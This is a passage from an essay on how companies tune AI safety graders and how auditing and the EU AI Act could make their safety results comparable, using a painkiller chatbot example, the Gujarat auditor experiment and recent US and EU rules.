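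More data can't fix the other weakness of B's grader. It flags 1% of the harmful painkiller replies and 1% of the harmless ones, so it can't tell them apart. The correction infers the number of harmful painkiller replies from the clearly harmful replies that the grader catches. If the chatbot's next version gives 40 harmful painkiller replies per 1,000 instead of 20, in place of harmless ones and with no other change, the true rate of harmful replies rises to 5%. B's grader still flags 1.89% of replies, and the correction still returns 3.0%. A's grader flags about 7.2%, which the correction turns into 5.0%.

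An organiser should therefore refuse to correct results from a grader whose sensitivity against the panel falls below a minimum, as NGSP refuses to certify a method whose results differ too much from its reference. Ideally, a grader would have to meet the minimum for each kind of harm separately. Eighty per cent might be a sensible starting minimum. B would then have to retune its grader or use another for the comparison, though it could keep its present grader for its own purposes.

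The anchor items also have to be commutable, meaning that graders make the same mistakes on them as on the outputs of the system under test. If the anchor set contained only obvious cases, such as bomb recipes and cake recipes, both graders would have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, and the correction would return 5% and 1% again. The companies could truthfully say they had calibrated to the same reference, but their results would disagree as much as before.

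Real outputs from several systems, in roughly the proportions in which those systems produce them, are safer for the common reference than obvious cases or invented replies. Panels agree on obvious cases, and an organiser can produce any number of invented replies, but a grader might react to something in the invented replies' style. Even with real outputs, a grader's sensitivity can vary a lot from one system to another, as Fiedler found for factual questions, so each new system needs at least a small labelled sample of its own.

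### Keeping the anchor items fresh

A deployer that knows the anchor items can tune its grader to get them right. Some tuning methods store individual examples, so this could happen by accident if staff include published anchor items in their local labels. If B's grader memorised the anchors, its measured sensitivity might rise to 0.90 even though it still missed painkiller replies outside the anchor set. The corrected figure would then be 1%, and B would pass.

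CAP avoids the problem by sending new blood samples each time. An organiser of grader tests could similarly send deployers fresh outputs three times a year and withhold the labels until everybody had answered. It would help to hide the outputs among ordinary traffic so that a deployer couldn't route them to a stricter grader. The deployer should also run the exact grader that produced its assurance claim, including any stored examples, and repeat the test after retuning.

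A patient group can't challenge labels that are kept secret. Rotating the items reduces this problem, because once a round is over the organiser can publish the items with the panel's labels and reasons, and use the objections to improve the next set. But the next set may be harder, which would make every grader look worse. Keeping some items secret and reusing them in the next round would let the organiser tell whether the graders or the items had changed.

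Labelling is probably the largest expense. If 3% of outputs are unsafe, a panel has to read about 10,000 random outputs to find 300 unsafe ones. Three raters spending a minute on each output would need 500 hours between them. The organiser can save time by sampling more heavily from outputs that at least one grader flagged, as long as it weights the results to restore the original mix. Companies in the same business could share the cost, but a panel for hospital assistants won't be much use to a maker of children's tutors.

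### Putting a second result beside the local one

Dual reporting is simpler than correction. Each company publishes two results, one from its local grader and one from a single fixed reference grader that no deployer controls. Suppose the reference grader flags 33 of the 1,000 outputs. A would report 5.45% and 3.3%, and B would report 1.89% and 3.3%. A buyer can compare the second figures directly, and the gap between a company's two figures shows roughly how strict its own standard is.

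A company can run a second grader on stored outputs at little expense and keep using its local test. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends balancing standardisation and customisation to allow for different languages, cultures and uses. Publishing the results from both graders is one way to do that. A regulator could also limit how far the local figure may fall below the reference figure, as the output floor does for banks.

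The reference figure can still mislead. A single grader may misclassify one system's safe replies as harmful, as happened with Claude 2.1, and companies would have a reason to train their chatbots to score well on a grader that everybody used. For the hospital assistant, the reference result might be bad for reasons that any pharmacist would dismiss. The hospital would have to explain the gap in writing, which may be the most useful part of the claim. Sales brochures tend to omit the less flattering of two figures, so the rule has to be that nobody may quote one without the other.

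A fixed core of prohibited outputs requires less agreement. Everyone would use the same labels to test for a short list of serious violations, such as instructions for mass-casualty weapons, and tune their graders freely for everything else. The experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggests that such a core could work for violence and crime, where their graders largely agreed, but not for regulated advice.

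In the painkiller example, a core made up of the ten clearly harmful replies would give A and B the same true rate, 1%, but it would also hide their whole disagreement. A buyer would learn about the worst failures from a passing result, but nothing about the borderline ones. Testing for rare failures also requires a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that core violations occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies, a company needs about 3,000 replies with no violations, and a grader that would have caught any.

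Companies can report a range of results over several wordings of the safety policy without involving anybody else. A reader who saw how far Zhang's twelve wordings moved DeepSeek V3's harmful rate would place less weight on any single figure. This requires twelve grading runs instead of one. A stricter version would pass a system only if it passed under every wording. But the range shows how much a grader's results vary, not how strict its standard is. B's results might stay between 1.7% and 2.0% under any wording of a policy that permits the painkiller replies. Somebody other than the deployer should also choose the wordings, since a company could pick twelve that it already knew would not hurt its results.

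### Judge Cards and audit cards

Weng and colleagues proposed the Judge Card, a short standard form for describing a grader. The card lists the model version, how software extracts a verdict from the model's answer, how many times the tester repeated each judgement, and the date of the check. An auditor needs these details to repeat the test, and recording them takes almost no effort.

The card also gives a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1:

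score = max(0, 1 − S × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U])

E is the excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites of the policy, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of changed verdicts that move in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient. U is the share of flips after equivalent rewrites that fall on clear cases, and S is a scaling constant. Weng and colleagues report scores from 0.03 to 0.70 on the same benchmark, a spread that accuracy figures would not have shown.

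A high score means that a grader follows its policy consistently. The score doesn't measure what the policy permits, so A's and B's graders could both score 1 while giving opposite verdicts on the painkiller replies. The weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are also a choice, and a buyer would learn more from the three components than from the total. Adding the grader's sensitivity and specificity on a named anchor set would make the card far more useful for comparing companies.

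In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) designed a broader form that covers the whole evaluation. It records who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also records the justifications, assumptions and limitations behind each choice. A completed form would supply many of the details that "passed independent safety testing" omits.

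Staufer and colleagues applied the form to 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025, scoring each item from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The reports did fairly well at describing what the testers had examined, with an average of 1.25. They averaged 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on the choice and payment of auditors, where 17 of the 20 gave no information.

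The scores measure disclosure, so a report that states and justifies the absence of any review gets full marks for that item. B could complete an excellent audit card without changing any labels. Some companies will call parts of the form confidential, and Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting those parts, which at least lets readers see that something is missing. Both kinds of card are worth having because they are easy to produce and give an auditor somewhere to start, but neither puts two local results on the same scale.

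### One test for every system

MLCommons takes a more centralised approach with AILuminate. It tests every chatbot against the same hazard categories and policy, and uses one grader instead of aligning many local ones, so differences in where local graders draw the line can't affect the result.

The grading scale offers some further protection, because most grades depend on how a chatbot compares with the reference models. If MLCommons changed to a stricter grader and the reference rate rose from 2% to 3%, the limit for "Good" would rise from 3% to 4.5%. A chatbot whose rate went from 2.5% to 3.75% would keep its grade. This works only if the chatbot and the reference models produce a similar mix of borderline replies. A chatbot with many more borderline replies could lose its grade just because the grader changed. The limit for "Excellent" doesn't depend on the reference models, so it lacks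 this protection.

A shared policy also brings back the problem local tuning was meant to solve. AILuminate's disclaimer rule suits a general chatbot but makes little sense on a hospital ward. AILuminate's prompts are also general, so a good grade can't show how a benefits helpline handles questions about benefits. A buyer could reasonably use AILuminate to compare the underlying models and a local test to judge the finished product.

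Governments have begun to agree on how evaluators should work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute summarises it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, written for third-party evaluators, addresses comparability both in generating outputs, where settings such as the randomness of replies matter, and in analysing them, where the scoring criteria matter. It also recommends keeping appropriate logs, which would let someone else grade the same outputs later.

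Written criteria alone wouldn't have settled how to grade the painkiller replies, because A and B could each have written down different criteria and applied them faithfully. The network's members could also run a proficiency test, in which a panel labels a few thousand outputs and every willing deployer grades the same ones. The results would show for the first time how much real companies' graders differ, and each company could learn how its own compared without having its name published.

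## Who writes the criteria and who chooses the auditor

Until somebody runs that proficiency test, most buyers will have to rely on independent auditors to check graders that companies have tuned to agree with their own staff. Auditors usually confirm only that a result is correct by stated criteria, and the company under audit may have written those criteria.

### What an auditor attests to

In many countries, accountants who give assurance on something other than past financial accounts, such as a factory's emissions, follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor measures a subject against criteria, and the auditor concludes whether the reported result is free from material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between the reported result and the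 one the criteria would give if applied properly.

For deployer B, the sports retailer, the subject is the chatbot's replies, the criteria are B's safety policy and labels, and the reported result is a flagged rate of 1.89%. An auditor who re-runs B's grader and also gets 1.89% has found no misstatement, even if the auditor thinks the painkiller replies are dangerous.

The auditor must judge the criteria separately, before accepting the job. Under ISAE 3000, the criteria must be suitable and available to the people who will use the report. If either condition fails and the client won't fix it, the auditor must decline unless the law requires the work. An auditor who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing, and one who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or disclaim a conclusion.

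The client can still write the criteria. ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or if they come from recognised expert bodies with an open process and are relevant to the report's users. Criteria that a client designs for one engagement get no such presumption, so the auditor has to examine them.

A claim described as "independently audited" may also have received either of two levels of assurance, reasonable or limited. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion on the result. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement.

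### Five tests of a tuned grader

ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The auditor decides how much each one matters in a given case.

Criteria are relevant if the result helps the report's intended users make decisions. B's flagged rate is relevant to B's managers but of little use to a buyer comparing B's chatbot with A's. The same criteria can therefore be suitable for some readers but not others. The IAASB tells auditors to consider how likely a report is to reach people other than its intended users. This is very likely if a sales team can quote the report.

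Completeness means leaving out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those users' decisions. B's policy leaves out the packet warning. That may not matter to a running club, but a walking group for pensioners would probably want to know. An auditor could look for such gaps by comparing the local policy with a broader public one. AILuminate requires a disclaimer on medical advice, so comparing B's policy with it should reveal the problem with the painkiller replies.

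Under the IAASB's test, criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them would get reasonably consistent results. If B's criteria consist only of a written policy, two auditors with different graders could easily disagree, as the six models tested by Vishnubhotla and colleagues did about regulated advice. Auditors who run the same tuned grader will get nearly the same figure, so to meet the test B would have to count the grader itself as part of the criteria, including its cut-off and any stored examples.

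That solution makes the criteria harder to understand, especially if the deployer tuned the grader with virtual tokens. Labels without a written rule are not much better, and they may also conflict with the IAASB's statement that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria.

Neutrality is probably the hardest test for a tuned grader to meet. Neutral criteria produce a result that is free from bias "as appropriate in the engagement circumstances", which leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. An auditor could ask whether the people who labelled the borderline replies stood to gain from the launch, and could run the grader on a competitor's outputs to check whether it favours the company's own. If it strongly favours them, it is hard to see how the criteria are neutral.

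A carefully tuned grader could pass all five tests for readers who know what it measures. But none of the tests requires two clients to use the same criteria. The IAASB lets particular users agree on their own criteria even where established ones exist, as long as the report warns that the result may not suit other purposes. It also says an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria. For a dose assistant, that would mean involving the hospitals that buy it.

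### Companies that choose their own controls

Computer security audits have for years used criteria written partly by the company being audited. A company that buys online payroll software often asks the supplier for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the general criteria, which cover security and four optional subjects such as privacy and availability. The supplier chooses the optional subjects, defines the boundary of the system and designs its own controls. An accountant then gives an opinion on whether the controls are well designed and, in a "Type 2" report, whether they worked over a period of months. Two suppliers could both get clean reports even if one cuts off a departing employee's access within an hour and the other takes a day.

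ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, also leaves the client a lot of choice. The client assesses its own risks and decides how much risk to accept. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's annex. A certification body audits the resulting management system.

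Both schemes record the client's choices in writing, though neither puts suppliers on a common scale. A Type 2 report describes the controls, the auditor's tests and the results, so a careful customer can find out how long the supplier takes to cut off access. In the Statement of Applicability, a company must explain what it omitted. The certificate doesn't include those explanations, so a buyer has to ask for the Statement, and the supplier may refuse.

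A deployer could write a similar statement for its grader. It would start from a public policy and list every rule that the local grader drops, loosens or tightens, with a reason for each. The hospital would write that it dropped the disclaimer rule because only clinicians can log in. B would have to disclose that it permits painkiller doses without a packet warning, and give a reason.

Such a statement shows how the local standard differs but not how much the difference affects the result. American securities regulation addresses a similar problem. Public companies often report their own measures of profit, such as "adjusted" earnings that leave out the cost of paying staff in shares. Since 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation G has required them to also give the most comparable measure under standard accounting rules (GAAP) and a numerical reconciliation of the two.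 A company that lost $20 million under GAAP might add back $35 million of share-based pay and $10 million of restructuring costs to report an adjusted profit of $25 million. An investor who considers share-based pay a real cost can subtract the $35 million again.

Deployers A and B could reconcile their results in the same way, using the labels that the reference panel gave their 1,000 shared outputs.

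| Unsafe replies | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| By the company's own labels | 50 | 10 |
| Less: painkiller replies that only the company calls unsafe | −20 | 0 |
| Plus: painkiller replies that only the panel calls unsafe | 0 | +20 |
| By the panel's labels | 30 | 30 |

Each company keeps its own figure, and the reader can see which kind of reply explains the difference. A customer with liver disease might decide that A's 50 is the right number. But accountants already had GAAP when Regulation G took effect, whereas deployers have no standard safety figure to reconcile to.

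### The Gujarat experiment

Good criteria don't help much if the auditor reports false results. The best evidence on how to prevent that comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

From 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

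Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers the information was unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Among plants in the comparison group that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees. Even that was less than the estimated cost of a proper audit for most plants, so some auditors had presumably skipped some measurements.

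The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system and left the others with the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
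- An independent technical agency made unannounced return visits, known as back-checks, to a random sample of plants. It measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a back-check was 20%.
- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

A 20% chance of a back-check per visit is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the checks were independent, an auditor who invented the readings for ten visits would have had only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never being back-checked.

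Near the end of the second year, the agencies also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low readings. Under the new system, the rate of false compliance readings was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution for the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

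A separate survey about six months after the last audit visit found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate reading.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Still, the old system in Gujarat had the same basic flaw as an AI audit in which the company picks and pays the auditor. Limits on repeat business and the threat of decertification had not fixed it.

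The experiment also suggests that outsiders could look for flagged rates clustered just below the pass mark. If many companies used a 2% pass mark and an unusual number reported rates of 1.8% or 1.9%, their auditors might be adjusting the figures. Honest companies that kept improving their chatbots until they just passed would produce the same cluster, so it would take back-checks to find out which explanation was right.

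### Honest auditors with different criteria

The auditors in Gujarat misreported the readings, but nobody disputed what the readings meant. Regulators set the limits, so a plant couldn't decide for itself what counted as pollution, and the back-checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors.

Suppose that all the Gujarat reforms apply to A and B. A lottery assigns each company an auditor, a central fund pays the fees, and another firm repeats a fifth of the work without warning. Each auditor runs the grader of the company it audits. A's auditor reports 5.45% and B's reports 1.89%, and the back-checks confirm both figures. The same chatbot still fails at one company and passes at the other, even though everybody has been honest.

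Independent auditing alone does not make companies' results comparable. This is easy to overlook in finance, where listed companies in the same country have independent auditors and usually follow the same accounting rules. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (Transparency Coalition, 2026) compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that let investors trust the figures of Apple and IBM. The comparison is fair with regard to independence, but investors can compare those two companies because both report under GAAP, and AI safety has no equivalent standard.

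An auditor's independence still matters without common criteria, because readers who don't trust B's auditor learn almost nothing from the audit, even about whether B's chatbot met B's own standard. Back-checks could also help with comparability if the agency relabelled a sample of outputs under a shared policy as well as the deployer's own. The agency could then detect both a false report and an unusually lenient grader in one visit.

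### Six companies and a December deadline

The most prominent plan for AI audits does not yet have either of these protections. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for companies with frontier (most capable) models. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest.

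The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety". Minimum internal standards for the companies' controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to convene their board committees by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the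 auditors to finish their work.

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an auditor following ISAE 3000 has to consider whether the criteria are suitable before accepting an engagement. Some companies may already have good drafts to show. Others might ask the new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be checking its own work.

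Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a similar concern about evaluators who helped design the controls they assess. Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the criticism still seems right. It doesn't go far enough for someone comparing results, however. Desai asks assessors to use defined criteria and explain their methods, and A's and B's auditors could both do so and still apply opposite rules about painkillers.

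Under the accord, the tested company chooses the auditor and writes the internal standards. The White House has announced no common grader or pass mark, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually give them shared criteria. That would be the opposite of the Gujarat reform, because it could make the six companies' results comparable without making the criteria independent of the companies.

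A government body could write criteria that no company controls. One candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department. However, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A common standard needs protection from both political and company pressure.

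### State laws and the British roadmap

Three American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California bills, summarises the three laws.

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest, because it requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for accessing, keeping and publishing the results. It also requires each developer to publish its own framework for catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. The state thus chooses the topics, and the developer writes much of the content. If an auditor checks each developer against its own framework, two developers could both comply while accepting quite different levels of risk. But because the frameworks are public, anyone can compare them, which readers of most assurance claims cannot do.

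California has concentrated on the auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register and bars unregistered people and firms from offering or conducting AI audits. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. Those groups could require every verifier to run a common anchor set, or they could cover only qualifications and conflicts of interest. Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a state commission to study auditor licensing and recommend legislation, which lawmakers may consider in early 2027.

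Britain also started with the auditors. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose the first and promised a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It judged the market too immature for the other two and left certification of AI products out of the project.

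This order makes sense for a young industry, although this one is growing fast. The government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. But even a skilled and ethical professional can only apply the criteria available, and the plan would not settle whose grader or pass mark to use.

The consortium will also map the information that assurance providers need from their clients, because firms are often reluctant to share it. This may matter more for graders than the consortium's other work. If the list included the local labels, the exact version of the grader and the stored examples, British auditors would have a basis for requesting them.

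### Management certificates and assurance levels

Buyers may also see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it has a Statement of Applicability and a list of controls that the organisation can exclude if it gives reasons. The auditor checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. One control, on testing, requires the organisation to define how it verifies its AI systems and by what criteria.

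The certificate covers the management system, not any test result. A and B could both earn one by documenting their safety policies, tuning their graders carefully and reviewing the results on schedule. A reader could reasonably infer from B's certificate that B has an orderly process for deciding what is safe, but not that its chatbot is safer than an uncertified competitor's. The certificate also doesn't replace the legal conformity assessment that some AI systems need in Europe.

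In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company at the lower levels and can rule out materially significant deception at the highest. The paper equates the first level with the best current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. It proposes the second, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

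These levels describe how sure the auditor is, not how strict the standard was. If the scale applied to B, a higher level would make readers more confident that B's rate was 1.89% by B's criteria. A buyer could easily take "Level 2" to mean "safer than Level 1", even though a Level 1 audit against A's policy might be much harder for a chatbot to pass.

Brundage and colleagues go further than the other schemes in wanting auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves, instead of just validating the company's preferred approach. They also recommend disclosing financial ties, urgently exploring other ways to pay for audits, and setting standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, and so could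 benefit if more companies needed audits.

Having the auditor write the criteria removes the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't make results comparable. If one audit firm treats the painkiller replies as unsafe and another doesn't, each is applying its own local standard. A company that can choose its auditor could then choose its criteria too, by hiring the more lenient firm. Auditor-written criteria therefore need something like Gujarat's random assignment of auditors, or a common reference on which every audit firm has to report. The paper's proposed "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation, could require either.

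Most of these plans also leave out the companies that tune graders. The accord, the Illinois law and the assurance levels all concern developers of frontier models. A sports retailer or benefits helpline that builds on someone else's model falls outside them, and an auditor may never examine its tuned grader.

### How flexible the criteria should be

There is a serious case for letting criteria vary. The UK government warns that certifying assurance processes too early could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and would make it harder for firms to update their methods. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and an AI company might release several versions of a chatbot in that time. Many firms have avoided the scheme because of the cost.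 Small companies would suffer most, and Desai warns against making assurance too expensive for them.

Fixed standards can also give wrong results in unusual settings, such as the hospital ward, and encourage companies to train for the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues come up.

Critics of company-written criteria reply that flexibility is most useful to the companies with the most to hide. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies grade "their own homework" has a poor record in many industries. The German banks' risk estimates are a good example. Audit firms have an interest in flexible criteria, because a professional has to interpret every bespoke standard, but they also have an interest in strict requirements that force companies to buy audits. Since both sides have a stake in the outcome, it helps to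 look at what each reason supports.

The worries about speed, cost and false consensus are good reasons not to impose one detailed standard on everyone yet, but they don't justify letting the tested company choose its auditor or withholding the criteria from customers. B could keep its painkiller rule, publish it, accept an auditor drawn by lot, and print the panel's count of 30 beside its own count of 10. Disclosing the painkiller replies would do B little harm if its customers really don't mind them.

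## What EU conformity assessment fixes and what it leaves to the provider

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to test certain AI systems before selling them and to record how they tested them. It leaves the choice of metric, grader and pass mark mostly to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

The testing rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. The others are systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. Deployer B's shop chatbot almost certainly falls outside both groups, so these rules don't limit how B tunes its grader. The hospital's dose assistant could well count as a medical device.

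### A late change of dates

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
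| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A provider that sells its first recruitment assistant in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without a conformity assessment, although the exemption may not last long for software that changes every month. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

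Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus's changes to the Act are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could also call the changes cosmetic with respect to testing, because the Omnibus did not amend Articles 9 and 15, which contain the main rules on how providers test.

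### Thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose"

Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires a provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The provider therefore has to choose a metric and a pass mark before the test. The article doesn't mention graders, so a provider that uses one also chooses which grader to use.

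The provider also defines the system's purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the legal definition of that purpose, which covers the uses described in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and any sales materials. A provider might justify a lenient threshold by describing its assistant as a tool for filling warehouse jobs, but if it also advertises the assistant in a brochure for "every kind of hiring", that broader use is part of the purpose too.

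The Act doesn't explain "probabilistic". Suppose the provider of a recruitment assistant sets a 2% limit on flagged outputs and runs its grader on 1,000 of the assistant's summaries of job applications. On the simplest reading, the assistant passes with up to 20 flagged summaries. A stricter provider might require 95% confidence that the true flagged rate is below 2%, which allows no more than 12 flagged summaries. Both rules are thresholds set in advance, and the provider can pick either.

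Article 9 also requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgement. For most Annex III systems, the provider will make it, at least until an authority investigates.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness (coping with errors and faults) and cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions. The word "appropriate" also leaves the required level of accuracy unspecified.

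Under Article 15, the provider must declare the system's accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. For a recruitment assistant, accuracy might mean how often its shortlist matches the one an experienced recruiter would draw up. The provider could declare that figure without reporting the share of the assistant's summaries that a grader flags as discriminatory, which customers would then have to ask for.

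Article 15 also directs the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. That work could produce a shared reference for graders, but the article sets no deadline for it.

Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to include the metrics, an explanation of why they suit the system, the test data and procedures, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. The dates let an inspector check whether the threshold was set before the test. Annex IV doesn't mention graders or local labels, but a provider probably couldn't explain a flagged rate without describing both. Authorities can demand the documentation, but customers have no general right to see it. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, supply these details in a simplified form.

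### Who checks the provider's choices

Providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance through internal control, the procedure set out in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. The provider therefore chooses the metric, the grader and the pass mark, and also decides whether they are appropriate.

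Authorities can still investigate later, and a provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower of the two for smaller companies). That gives providers a reason to take internal control seriously, but two honest providers can still use different decision lines.

Biometric systems get more outside scrutiny. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, their providers must use a notified body (an assessment organisation designated by a national authority) unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case they can choose internal control instead. A standard can therefore replace an outside assessor, so it matters more that the standard is demanding.

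The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The body can require further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. It could reject a grader that was lenient about its owner's typical mistakes. But the provider normally chooses the notified body, and Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the use of private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

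The European Parliament and Council created an exception for some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it, and a notified body carries it out on the Commission's behalf. As in the Gujarat experiment, the company doesn't choose its assessor. However, it still pays the assessor directly. Since the exception excludes AI in regulated products, it will apply to little besides biometrics.

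AI in a regulated product follows the product's own assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body but write in a personal capacity, argue that this approach neglects risks specific to AI. The Act classes such AI as high-risk only if the product already needs third-party assessment, and legislators wrote many of those product rules to address other dangers.

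### An employer retunes the grader

Suppose the recruitment assistant's provider treats remarks about career gaps as unsafe, because they can disadvantage people who stopped work to raise children or recover from illness. Before launch, the provider's grader flags 16 of 1,000 summaries, or 1.6%. The limit is 2%, so the assistant passes and the provider completes its internal control.

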